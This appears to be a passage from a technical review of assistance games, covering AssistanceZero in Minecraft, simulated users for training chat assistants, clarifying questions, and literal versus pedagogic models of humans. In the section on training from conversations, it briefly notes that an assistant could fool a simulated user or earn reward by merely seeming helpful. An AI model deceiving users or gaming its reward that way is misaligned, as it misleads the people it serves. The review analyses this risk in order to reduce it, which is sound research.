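Laidlaw and colleagues also trained two assistants with methods similar to those used for language models. For the first, they generated 10,000 episodes of the cloned human model building houses, removed the goal from the records, and trained a network to predict the next action. Like autocomplete for programmers, this *pretrained* assistant acts when it is confident about what the human would do next and otherwise mostly waits. They produced the second by *supervised fine-tuning*, training the pretrained network further to copy an expert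 player who had helped people build. They tried 540 combinations of training settings and kept the best one.

For this comparison they used the piKL human model, which builds faster than the cloned one.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's place and break actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (human model alone) | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
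| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The AssistanceZero assistant saved 66 actions, and the other two saved four or five. One reason may be that predicting a person's next action is different from helping them. If the person is about to place a block, an assistant that places the same block saves one action, but an assistant that builds the other side of the roof saves many.

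The comparison is weaker evidence about language models than the names suggest. The fine-tuned assistant had only nine episodes of expert help to copy, whereas language model developers fine-tune on far more. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce responses that people prefer. The researchers explain that RLHF usually compares single responses, and that it is hard to judge whether an assistant in the game should have moved left or up. More than half of an assistant's actions are such movements.

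### Sixteen people and a human expert

Sixteen people then played the game with the assistants. Each got a different house from the test set and built it five times, first as practice and then in four conditions: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant, and with an experienced Minecraft player who could not see the goal either. The researchers varied the order of the conditions so that practice would not favor one of them, and they did not tell participants which helper they had.

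Participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They needed significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05 in a one-sided test). Several participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections.

These ratings are evidence that an assistant trained only with a simulated human can help real people build houses it has never seen. But the study had only 16 participants, and the 90% confidence intervals are about 0.4 points either way. Participants also worked from a complete blueprint that never changed, so the study does not test whether the assistant can help someone who decides on the roof only after seeing the walls, as many people probably would without a blueprint.

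### From blocks to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in the same way. The actions would be chat messages, and the state would be the conversation so far. The hidden goal would be a written description of a task, drawn from a large collection. One language model, perhaps fine-tuned on real chats, would be given the task and play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. For a programming assistant, the goal could be a set of tests that the code must pass.

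Training an assistant this way is expected to improve on RLHF in two ways. An assistant that earns its reward at the end of a conversation has a reason to ask clarifying questions early. It also gains less from deception, because a judge who knows the task would give a low score even if the simulated user were fooled. If some tests are hidden from the user, the assistant has a reason to look for bugs that the user would miss.

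The second benefit depends on where the reward comes from. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) proposes simulated users that also produce their own private evaluation of the assistant, which serves as the reward. This reward may track real satisfaction more closely, but an assistant trained on it could again get high reward by only seeming helpful.

**How realistic the simulated user has to be.** In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small language model as assistants that differed only in the simulated user they practiced with. The user's goal, such as rewriting a text concisely, came from real chat records. The simulated user and the judges knew the goal, but the assistant did not. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a user. Another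 was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had written to chatbots.

The researchers then had 283 people compare the assistants side by side on writing tasks, over at least five turns. The assistant trained with the role-playing user won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained original, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1% of its comparisons with the original and 57.3% of those with the role-play version.

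A test in which the two assistants swapped simulated users suggests why. The judges gave the assistant trained with the role-playing user 88.5 out of 100 when it worked with that user, but 72.9 when it worked with the fine-tuned one. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored 82.5 with that user and 88.7 with the role-playing one. Role-playing models are cooperative and predictable, so practicing with them leaves an assistant unprepared for people who are vague or change direction. A larger role-playing model brought no significant gain, but a larger fine-tuned model did. As in Minecraft, the human model needed data from real people.

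The experiment provides less evidence about inferring hidden goals. The judges scored the general quality of the responses, and participants' comments were often about style and organization. The training also made no significant difference in mathematics or programming, where success depends less on the interaction.

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) reward an assistant for how much of a hidden goal it recovers. They split a very detailed description of an image into separate details and remove some of them. A language model turns the rest into a short request, such as one for a picture of a family having breakfast. The simulated user knows the full description but answers only what the assistant asks, and may run out of patience. The assistant then writes its own description of the image, and its reward is the share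 of the removed details that this description contains. If it recovers three of four removed details, the reward is 0.75.

The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters in this way and tested it in a preregistered study (one whose plans are fixed in advance) with 76 people and 456 sessions. The trained model helped people match a reference image significantly better than the untrained one did, with fewer questions, in less time and at lower cost. This is stronger evidence than earlier work of this kind offered. M R and colleagues point out that the preliminary study for UserRL (2025), a set of training environments with simulated users for tasks such as travel planning, had only five participants. However, a reference image gives people a definite goal, much like the blueprint in Minecraft.

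Neither of these experiments uses AssistanceZero. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing methods for solving assistance games, including AssistanceZero, do not carry over to goals in natural language. A network can have an output for every option at every position in a house, because the positions are fixed and each has ten options, but a request to make an omelet has no such fixed set of positions and options.

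They also fix a model of the user, which gives an assistance POMDP, but they approximate its solution during the conversation instead of training for it. A language model suggests a few things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. The assistant then simulates the user's answers to a possible question and estimates how well it could act after each one. It asks the question only if the expected improvement outweighs the user's effort in reading and answering it.

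Suppose the more likely of two interpretations has a probability of 0.6, and acting on the right one scores 0.9 and on the wrong one 0.2. Acting immediately has an expected score of $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.62$. A question that reveals the right interpretation raises this to 0.9, so the assistant should ask if doing so lowers the score by less than 0.28. If the user can correct a wrong attempt, acting first becomes more attractive, because the user has to reply with a correction only 40% of the time.

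Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the method on simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, depending on whether the examples given to the assistant included the user it was helping. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The new method did better even though it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, and so lost the advantage of mixing learning and acting. But the users were simulated, and the method looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful because it makes a better one possible.

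## What is lost when the human is not assumed to coordinate with the assistant?

A designer who computes an assistant's best response to a fixed human model may give up whatever the person and the assistant could gain by adjusting to each other. The simulated builder that Laidlaw and colleagues used for training never changed its habits to suit the assistant, but a real person might. After a week with an assistant that fetches the coffee whenever someone looks at the jar, most people would start looking at the jar on purpose.

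### Measuring the loss

The loss from using a human model $\hat\pi_H$ is the value of the joint optimum minus the value of the best response to that model:

$$L(\hat\pi_H) = \max_{\pi_H,\, \pi_R} J(\pi_H, \pi_R) \;-\; \max_{\pi_R} J(\hat\pi_H, \pi_R).$$

The loss is never negative, because the first maximum is over all pairs of policies and the second is over only the pairs in which the human follows $\hat\pi_H$.

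Some of this loss may come from human error rather than a lack of coordination. If the modeled human drops one cup in ten, the pair will fall short of the joint optimum even if the assistant knows the goal. To isolate the effect of coordination, a researcher can compare two equally error-prone modeled humans, one who acts as if alone and one who considers how the assistant will interpret each action.

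The joint optimum is an ideal, because nobody can program a person to follow the human's policy in it, so the loss relative to it is the most that coordination could add. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest, however, that computing the joint optimum may help to train people to be better teachers.

### Four drinks and four cups

Suppose a human wants tea, coffee, juice or milk, each with probability 0.25. The human touches one of four colored cups, and the assistant then serves a drink. The reward is 1 for the right drink and 0 for a wrong one, and the color of the cup has no effect on the drink.

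A literal human, who pursues the goal as if alone, has no reason to prefer any cup and touches one at random. The assistant learns nothing from this, so its best response has an expected reward of 0.25. If the two agree beforehand that red means tea, blue means coffee, green means juice and yellow means milk, the reward is 1, so assuming a literal human loses 0.75.

A designer who does not assume that the human coordinates with the assistant gives up mutual adjustment between their policies. Fixing the human's policy causes no loss whenever that policy is the human's half of an optimal pair. For example, "Touch the red cup if you want tea, the blue cup if you want coffee" and so on is a fixed policy that depends only on the goal. A designer can put it into the assistance POMDP, and the best response to it earns 1.

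To write down a signaling policy, a designer has to know which one people will use. There are 24 codes that match four cups to four drinks, all equally good. If the assistant expects one code and the human picks one at random, the assistant serves the right drink 25% of the time on average, the same as if the human had not signaled. With 9 of the 24 codes, it gets every drink wrong. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) has a smaller example. Two training runs each find a perfect convention, but a player from one run paired with a player from the other earns nothing.

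Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) note in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* that people usually settle on the obvious convention, such as pressing a blue button to ask for a blue object. Game theorists call such a convention a *focal point*, and Fisac and colleagues expect that assistants will need to account for it. There is no obvious convention for pairing four cups with four drinks.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* treats coordination as a separate difficulty from computing the best pair of policies, which is already NP-hard to approximate closely. When the human and the assistant learn separately, part of the regret comes from searching for a good pair and part from coordination. The coordination part depends partly on how often the plan changes.

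### Taking turns to adjust

A designer can start from any human policy, compute the assistant's best response, then the human's best response to that, and so on, instead of searching directly for the best pair of policies. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) calls this alternating maximization.

The shared reward never falls as the players take turns best-responding to each other, because each could always keep their current policy. Milli and Dragan (2019) show in *Literal or Pedagogic Human* that this holds even if the human's new policy is not a best response, as long as it does at least as well as the old one with the current assistant.

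The procedure must stop if it accepts only improvements and there are finitely many policies. *Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP* (2021) proves this for policies with limited memory. The procedure stops at a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing alone. Every optimal pair is a Nash equilibrium, but *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* notes that a Nash equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than an optimal pair.

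The cups show how the procedure gets stuck. Suppose that touching a cup now costs 0.05 and the human may also touch nothing.

1. The human touches a cup at random. The assistant learns nothing and always serves tea. The expected reward is $0.25 - 0.05 = 0.20$.
2. The human's best response is to stop touching cups, since they make no difference. The expected reward rises to 0.25.
3. The assistant's best response to a human who never signals is to keep serving tea. Nothing changes, and the procedure stops.

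Under the best code, the human would leave the cups alone for tea and touch a different cup for each of the other drinks, which earns $1 - 0.75 \times 0.05 = 0.9625$. To reach this code, either the human would have to start signaling while the assistant still ignores signals, or the assistant would have to start responding to signals the human never sends. Neither change raises the reward by itself. Even when signals are free, the human gains nothing by replacing random touches with a code that the assistant ignores.

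The usual remedy is to restart from many random policies. With unlimited restarts, the procedure finds the joint optimum with probability 1, but this helps only a designer who can also choose the human's policy. A real human and assistant stuck at 0.25 would have to agree on a code to do better.

### Teaching an assistant that expects an expert

In the cup example, the literal human's behavior gives the assistant no information about the goal. Usually it gives some, and then the human has a reason to act in ways that reveal more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in 2016 that when an assistant responds optimally to a human who acts as a lone expert, the human can sometimes do better by acting differently.

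In one example, a human and an assistant make office supplies. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The assistant then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1 - \theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and only the human knows its value.

An expert acting alone makes two of whichever item is worth more, and one of each only if $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. The assistant's best response is to make 90 paperclips after seeing two paperclips, 90 staples after two staples, and 50 of each after one of each. With this assistant, the total reward is $92\theta$ if the human makes two paperclips, $92(1-\theta)$ if they make two staples, and 51 if they make one of each. The human should therefore make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55.

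At $\theta = 0.49$, for example, the human gives up 0.02 in reward by making one of each instead of two staples. The total reward rises from 46.92 to 51 because the assistant then makes 50 of each instead of 90 staples. The assistant has no reason to change its policy, so the two are in equilibrium after the human adjusts once.

Averaged over all values of $\theta$, the pair with the teaching human earns slightly more than the expert pair, about 69.27 compared with 69. Only the roughly 11% of people who are nearly indifferent between paperclips and staples benefit.

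The gain was clearer in a simulated navigation task. The human steered a robot across a grid for the first half of the episode, then the robot moved by itself from a random position. It estimated the human's reward with a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. An expert went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A teaching human also visited the second-best area.

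Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used an approximation to compute the teaching routes. Each route balanced the human's own reward against a close match to what the robot would expect, on average, from someone with those preferences. Over 500 random reward functions, teaching led to significantly lower regret than expert behavior (p < 0.0001). The robot used the same learning method in both cases, so the improvement came entirely from the change in the human's behavior.

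Teaching worked best when the robot expected the human's behavior to be somewhere between random and perfect. A robot that expects random behavior learns nothing from the human's route. If it expects perfect behavior, it predicts the same route for many reward functions, so the human cannot show which one is right.

### Humans who respond to the assistant's plan

In these examples the human adjusts to an assistant that expects an expert. A designer can also build the human's adjustment into the assistant's planning. This is difficult because the human's behavior then depends on the assistant's policy, which the designer is still computing.

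Malik and colleagues get around this by planning backward from the last step, so the planner already knows how the assistant would respond later to each human action. It can then calculate how much each action is worth to a human with a given goal, and from that predict how the human will act. The designer fixes only the rule that turns these values into actions, such as always choosing the best or following the Boltzmann rule, rather than the human's whole policy. The planner then searches only the assistant's actions. In a cooking game with three recipes, it took 0.11 seconds, compared with 395 seconds for the original reduction.

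In one version of the game, a sandwich needs one portion of meat and two of bread, and soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. Every turn, the human and the assistant each prepare one portion or nothing. The reward is 1 for the right dish and 0 otherwise, and the human cannot say which dish they want.

A literal human who wants a sandwich begins with meat or bread, and one who wants soup begins with any of the three ingredients. If the human prepares bread first, the assistant's probability that they want a sandwich rises only from 0.5 to 0.6, because a literal human starts with bread half the time when they want a sandwich and a third of the time when they want soup.

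In the joint solution, the human prepares tomatoes if they want soup and does nothing if they want a sandwich. Someone cooking alone would never stand idle, but here idling clearly signals that the human wants a sandwich. If the game lasts two turns, the pair can still make the sandwich, because they have four moves between them and it needs only three.

With three ingredients and various numbers of recipes, the joint solution always produced the right dish, while a literal human paired with the assistant's best response to them failed up to half of the time. A test with four recipes suggests that the human's behavior made the difference. A perfectly rational literal human and an assistant with the correct model of them succeeded in 70% of games. When the human signaled instead, the same assistant succeeded in every game, so an assistant that expected signals could not have done better.

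Fisac and colleagues combine the same kind of planning with a Boltzmann-rational human who sees the assistant's move before choosing their own. The human is *pedagogic*, meaning that they choose actions partly for what these tell the assistant, and the assistant is *pragmatic*, meaning that it interprets actions with this in mind. Each policy depends on the other, so the solution is a pair that remains consistent when each responds to the other. In a cooking game with four recipes, the probability of success was as follows:

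| Human's reliability | Literal human and best response | Pedagogic human and pragmatic assistant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K = 1$ | 24% | 29% | 6 points |
| $K = 2.5$ | 38% | 70% | 32 points |
| $K = 5$ | 46% | 97% | 52 points |
| Always chooses the best action | 71% | 100% | 29 points |

$K$ is the reliability parameter of the Boltzmann rule. Both humans in a row have the same $K$, so the difference reflects coordination rather than skill, although they value their actions differently. The difference is small for a very erratic human, whose signals are hard to read, and largest at $K = 5$. One likely reason is that a pedagogic human sees that an ambiguous action could ruin the meal and so seldom takes one by accident, while a literal human sees no harm in it.

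Sometimes the outcome depends only on how the assistant interprets the human's behavior. In another example, the human wants soup but the assistant believes they want salad. The human waits instead of chopping spinach. The pragmatic assistant concludes that they want soup, since someone who wanted salad would have chopped the spinach. The literal assistant doesn't draw this inference, so it makes the wrong dish.

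These gaps come from small games with simulated humans who behave exactly as the designer assumed. The reward is all or nothing, so an early misunderstanding can lose it. The human also cannot speak. If they could say "soup" for a small penalty, most of the gap would disappear.

In a pilot study, Malik and colleagues also had 12 people, ten of them with a technical background, cook with two virtual assistants. One assistant was trained on the joint solution and the other on the literal model. Each person played one game with each assistant at each number of recipes from two to five. Averaged over all games, the first assistant was only slightly more successful (p = 0.08). It did significantly better with five recipes, but that comparison used 12 games per assistant. Ten of the 12 people preferred the first assistant.

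The researchers told participants that one assistant was a "student" that expected to be taught and the other an "observer" that did not. This may have affected both how people played and how they rated the assistants. But many participants said they behaved similarly with both, and one said she chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. This is some evidence that people teach without being asked to, at least in a two-turn game.

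### The most a literal model can reveal

In the sandwich example, bread raised the assistant's belief only to 0.6. Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fisac prove in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that literal models have such limits in general. Lazarski's thesis on the same work, *One Step to Alignment* (2026), emphasizes that the limit holds no matter how rational the human is.

Suppose the human has one of two goals, A or B, and takes an action that is among the best for both. A perfectly rational literal human with several equally good actions picks one at random. If there are $k$ best actions for A and $m$ for B, the probability of seeing this action is $1/k$ under A and $1/m$ under B. If the assistant's belief in A was $b$ before the action, it is now

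$$\frac{m\,b}{m\,b + k\,(1-b)},$$

which is less than 1 unless the assistant was already certain.

Lazarski and Fisac illustrate this with a game in which a human and an assistant build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The human adds one block, then the assistant adds another. The *wide* shape needs both new blocks at the side. The *tall* shape, an L, needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block scores 1 and each incorrect block scores −1.

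A literal human who wants the wide shape must put their block at the side, so $k = 1$. One who wants the tall shape can put it at the side or on top, so $m = 2$. If the assistant's belief in the wide shape is $b$, a block at the side raises it to

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

With $b = 0.3$, the belief that the human wants the wide shape rises to 0.46. The assistant still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human puts their block on top instead, the assistant concludes that they want the tall shape and puts its block at the side, which also completes the tall shape. A human who wants the wide shape therefore has no way to get it. The same happens whenever $b$ is below one third.

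At $b = 0.3$, people who want the tall shape earn 2 and people who want the wide one earn 0, so the average is $0.7 \times 2 = 1.4$. A coordinated pair always earns 2, so the loss is 0.6. The loss is $2b$ when $b$ is below one third and $1 - b$ when it is above, so it peaks at about 0.67. If the assistant could ask which shape the human wants before they move, with a penalty of 0.2 for asking, the loss at $b = 0.3$ would fall to 0.2.

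The limit also depends on the assumption that a human with two equally good actions takes each half of the time. Suppose the assistant has learned from watching this person that they start tall shapes at the side only 10% of the time. A block at the side then raises its belief in the wide shape from 0.3 to $0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1) = 0.81$, and the assistant builds the right shape. An assistant that models someone's habits can exceed the limit even if that person never tries to teach it.

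### Four imagined players

For a human whose habits the assistant does not know, Lazarski and Fisac use the chain of imagined players mentioned earlier. It has four members:

- **H0** is the literal human.
- **R1** is an assistant that assumes it is helping H0. It usually picks the action that looks best given its belief, but sometimes picks another.
- **H2** is a pedagogic human who knows how R1 would interpret and respond to each action, and chooses accordingly.
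- **R3** is the pragmatic assistant that actually runs. It assumes that it is helping H2.

At $b = 0.3$, suppose R1 follows the Boltzmann rule with a reliability of 1. If the human's block goes at the side, R1 puts its own block at the side 46% of the time. If the human's block goes on top, R1 also puts its own on top 12% of the time, by mistake. H2 can then expect these rewards:

| H2 wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
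|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.92 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.08 | 1.76 |

H2 should put the block at the side for the wide shape and on top for the tall one. R3 can therefore tell the shape from a single move, even though one of these moves was ambiguous to R1, and the pair earns 2 whichever shape the human wants.

Alternating best responses would stay at 1.4 if R1 always did what looked best to it. R1 would then build the tall shape whatever the human did, so H2 would have no reason to prefer either action. Because R1 sometimes makes a mistake, a block at the side gives H2 some chance of getting the wide shape.

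### When one round is enough

Lazarski and Fisac prove that R3 and H2 are jointly optimal in the games mentioned earlier, where H2 has a different best action for every goal and gives up no reward by choosing it. The pair earns as much as if the assistant had known the goal from the start, and no pair can earn more.

Once the designer has solved the problem for an assistant that knows the goal, a computer can check both conditions in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of assistant actions. If the game fails the check, the algorithm reports this and returns no policy.

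Many games fail this condition. It requires each goal to have at least one action of its own, which rules out the Minecraft game because it has far more goals than actions. The office supplies game fails because signaling slightly reduces the reward, for example by 0.02 at $\theta = 0.49$.

The method fails in the four-cup example for a more basic reason. H0 touches cups at random, so R1 learns nothing from H0's choice, and H2 gains nothing by choosing one cup over another. The method strengthens existing differences in how a literal human would behave, and can't create a code without them. Lazarski and Fisac describe H0's behavior as a kind of focal point that both players can work out independently. They leave to future work games in which one action is best for several goals and so only narrows down which goal the human has.

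The experiment consists of calculations for the block game, without human participants. The calculations varied the assistant's starting belief and the reliability of the human and of R1. R1's belief leveled off at the limit, while R3's rose towards certainty as the human became more reliable.

How reliable the human has to be depends heavily on the starting belief. The table gives the assistant's belief in the wide shape after a block at the side, calculated from the paper's formulas with a reliability of 1 for R1.

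| Starting belief | Most a literal model allows | R3, human with $K = 1$ | R3, $K = 2$ | R3, $K = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.019 |

At a starting belief of 0.3, a fairly reliable human can get R3 to build the wide shape. At 0.01, R3 would still build the tall shape unless $K$ were above about 270. This is because R1 would almost certainly build the tall shape whatever the human did, so H2 has little reason to care where the block goes, even when they want the wide shape. The paper's claim that the human can correct R3 from any starting belief therefore holds for a perfectly rational human, but not for an ordinary one facing a confident assistant.

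The block game is also an easy test of coordination. In the optimal pair, the assistant puts its block at the side whatever the human does, so it does not need to infer the shape. The human only needs to know where the assistant's block will go and put their own in the remaining place. A person who does not know this, and starts a tall shape at the side as H0 sometimes would, will get the wrong shape from R3. Milli and Dragan consider this risk a reason to prefer literal assistants.

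## What goes wrong when the model of the human is wrong?

A pragmatic assistant can read meaning into actions that people did not intend as signals, as in the block game. A literal assistant misses the signals of people who do try to inform it. Milli and Dragan asked in 2019 which mistake a designer should prefer to risk.

### Four pairings

In one example, an assistant has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. It knows that the pavement is always allowed, and it watches a person walk past. If the grass is forbidden, the person takes the pavement. If the grass is allowed, a literal human takes either route with equal probability, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed.

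Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 1/2 that the grass is allowed, and the person takes the pavement. A literal assistant lowers that probability to 1/3. A pragmatic assistant, which Milli and Dragan call a "pedagogic robot", lowers it to 0, because a person who wanted to teach would have used the grass if it were allowed.

To compare the pairings, suppose the assistant then has to cross the park itself. The reward for walking on the grass is 1 if it is allowed and −1 if it is not, and the reward for going around is 0. Asking first subtracts 0.1 from the reward. After seeing someone on the pavement, the literal assistant asks, while the pragmatic assistant goes around.

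| Human | Assistant | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 0.50 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.45 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.425 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 0.25 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings come in this order, with ties possible, in every game with a shared reward. Write $H_0$ and $H_1$ for the literal and pedagogic human, and $R_0$ and $R_1$ for the literal and pragmatic assistant. Then

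$$J(H_1, R_1) \;\geq\; J(H_1, R_0) \;\geq\; J(H_0, R_0) \;\geq\; J(H_0, R_1).$$

Each inequality follows in one step. $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$, so no other assistant does better with that human. $H_1$ does at least as well with $R_0$ as $H_0$ does, since the pedagogic human is meant to improve on the literal one. $R_0$ is the best response to $H_0$, so $R_1$ does no better with that human.

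Under this ranking, a literal assistant is the better choice in the worst case, because it does worst with a literal human and a pragmatic assistant does even worse with that human. But a designer may care more about the average over all users, and in the park the pragmatic assistant has the higher average reward if more than about 78% of people teach. The ranking also does not determine which mistake loses more reward relative to the right assistant for that person, because its two middle terms involve different humans.

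### What people did when asked to teach

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on recordings that Ho and colleagues had made of 60 people. Each person moved through small grids with a goal worth 10 points and tiles in three colors. Each color was either safe or subtracted 2 points per step, which gives eight possible reward functions. Ho's team told one group that only their own points counted, and told the other that a learner would watch their route and then act in another grid, with the learner's points added to their own. People in the teaching group more often visited several safe colors and walked over safe tiles repeatedly.

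The assistants watched these routes and guessed the reward function. The human models came from earlier cognitive science research. The pedagogic model treats people as earning a bonus for each step that raises a literal observer's belief in the true reward function. The pragmatic assistant uses this model to interpret routes.

As the theory predicts, the pragmatic assistant was significantly less accurate with people who were not teaching than the literal assistant was with people who were. But the literal assistant was also slightly more accurate than the pragmatic one with people who were teaching, though not significantly. When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pragmatic assistant was more accurate, so it failed to do better with real teachers because they differed from the model.

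One possible reason is that some people in the teaching group did not teach. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of them, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the other group. In a simulation where 70% of people taught, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90%, about ten points lower than when everyone followed the pedagogic model. The literal assistant's accuracy hardly changed.

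Milli and Dragan also modeled people who switch between teaching and acting literally from step to step. When they assumed that everyone taught half of the time, the best fit for the group as a whole, the pragmatic assistant was still 97% accurate. When they estimated the proportion separately for each person, it was 90% accurate, because a single average leaves out differences between people.

These mixtures explain only part of the result, because a pragmatic assistant with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that real people also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified, and that these departures harm literal assistants less. Giving the pragmatic assistant the better-fitting mixture model did not improve its guesses.

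### A better prediction can give a worse inference

Milli and Dragan explain how a more accurate model of behavior can make an assistant worse at inferring goals. Their example uses abstract symbols, but it also works in the kitchen. Over nine mornings, the assistant records where a person goes first:

| Wanted drink | Tea cupboard | Fridge | Coffee cupboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea (3 mornings) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
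| Coffee (6 mornings) | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Model A matches these frequencies exactly. Model B does the same for tea but reverses the proportions for coffee, so it predicts that coffee drinkers go to the fridge two thirds of the time. Model A gives the recorded movements four times the probability that model B does.

Only the fridge leaves any doubt about the drink. If the assistant considers tea and coffee equally likely beforehand, model A leaves it at even odds when the person goes to the fridge, and model B gives coffee a probability of 2/3. Two of the three fridge visits were in fact for coffee. Model B therefore gives the true drinks on those three mornings a joint probability of $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac23 \times \tfrac23 = 0.148$, compared with $\left(\tfrac12\right)^3 = 0.125$ for model A. (The paper prints one factor of 2/3 too many for model B, which would reverse the result.)

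Model B does better here because its error happens to offset an error in the assistant's prior. The person wanted coffee on two thirds of the mornings, but the prior was even. With the correct prior, model A would also give coffee a probability of 2/3 at the fridge, and model B would overestimate it. Correcting one part of an assistant's assumptions while leaving another part wrong can therefore make the assistant worse.

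In a simpler case, a model of the human could predict behavior more accurately without helping the assistant infer the person's goal. If it learned that everyone rinses a cup before doing anything else, it would predict many more movements correctly, but the assistant would know no more about which drink the person wants.

### The case for pragmatic assistants

In response to this criticism, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) argue that a pragmatic assistant responds more to what the human does, whether or not its model is accurate, and that this gives people more control over the outcome. It also counteracts the overconfidence of literal assistants, which can ignore a person's only available correction because of the inference ceiling described in the last section.

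Their block game shows when this argument is strong. Suppose the assistant's starting belief in the wide shape is 0.3 and everyone acts with perfect reliability. A literal assistant earns 1.4 with either kind of human. The pragmatic assistant earns 2 with a human who signals and 1.3 with one who does not. Wrongly assuming that people signal lowers the reward by 0.1, while wrongly assuming that they don't lowers it by 0.6. The pragmatic assistant does better on average if more than one person in seven signals.

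At a starting belief of 0.1, the pragmatic assistant instead has the larger loss. It loses 0.7 with a literal human, because it treats every block at the side as a request for the wide shape, although most people want the tall one. The literal assistant loses only 0.2 with a human who signals. The two losses are equal at a starting belief of 0.2. Above one third, the two assistants make the same moves.

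An assistant that responds strongly to deliberate signals also responds strongly to accidental ones, so how much control people gain depends on whether they know how it will interpret them. Milli and Dragan did not test this, because the people in the recordings they used never saw what an assistant had concluded and so could not correct it. Lazarski and Fisac did not test it either, because they calculated their results for modeled humans. The pilot study by Malik and colleagues did pair people with both kinds of assistant, but its games lasted two turns and participants knew which assistant expected to be taught. A more informative test would let people work with each assistant for many turns, without telling them how it interprets them, and record how often they change its conclusions.

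### People who are still learning what they like

All these models assume that the human knows the goal. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, studies people who are still finding out what they want. A *multi-armed bandit* is a standard problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. In the assistive version, the human requests an option and the assistant decides which one they get. Only the human experiences the reward, so the assistant has to rely on the requests.

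If the human already knows which option is best and only makes occasional mistakes, the assistant can do well by providing whatever the human has requested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the total regret then stays below a fixed limit, however long the two continue. For example, if one of two coffee blends is worth 1 more than the other, a person who asks for the better one 60% of the time would get the wrong one on 40% of mornings without help. With this assistant, the expected number of wrong cups over a lifetime is at most about 50, and at most 2.5 if the person is right 90% of the time.

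The same rule can fail when the human is still learning. Suppose the person knows that the house blend is worth 0.5 to them. A new blend is worth 1 on 80% of occasions and 0 on the rest, so it is better on average. The person tries the new blend first, and with probability 0.2 the cup is bad. If it is, they judge the blend by that one cup and ask for the house blend. If the assistant settles ties in favor of the latest request, it serves the house blend. The person then learns nothing more about the new blend and keeps asking for the house blend, and the assistant treats each request as more evidence that they prefer it. From then on, the two lose an average of 0.3 per cup compared with serving the new blend.

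Chan and colleagues prove that a learner who always requests what has seemed best so far can fall into this kind of trap. Counting requests works for a person who knows what they like because their random slips cancel out over time. A learner's mistake, however, affects what they experience next, so it can lead them to repeat it.

An assistant that models the person's learning can break the cycle by sometimes serving the new blend unasked. Serving it on the 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th cups, and so on, uses only nine of the first 1,000 cups, but the number keeps growing, so the person's opinion of the new blend eventually becomes accurate. Chan and colleagues prove that such a schedule, combined with the counting rule, brings average regret per round down to zero, provided the person most often requests the option with the best average so far. In one of their simulations, the best assistant for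 a learner first explored on the person's behalf, then watched what they chose, and then kept to the best option. The assistant for a person who already knew what they liked had no exploration phase.

"The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit" shows that people who learn better by themselves are not always easier to help. Suppose a person choosing between two coffee blends asks for the same one again after a good cup and the other after a bad cup. If the blends give a good cup 80% and 50% of the time, this person drinks the worse one on about 29% of mornings and never improves. But an assistant that knows this habit can infer from each request whether the last cup was good. It then has the same information as if it had tasted the coffee itself, and can choose as well as the best possible learner. An assistant that didn't know the habit and took each request as a considered preference would miss this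 information.

If the model is wrong in the other direction, a person who settled on the house blend years ago will keep getting coffee they didn't ask for.

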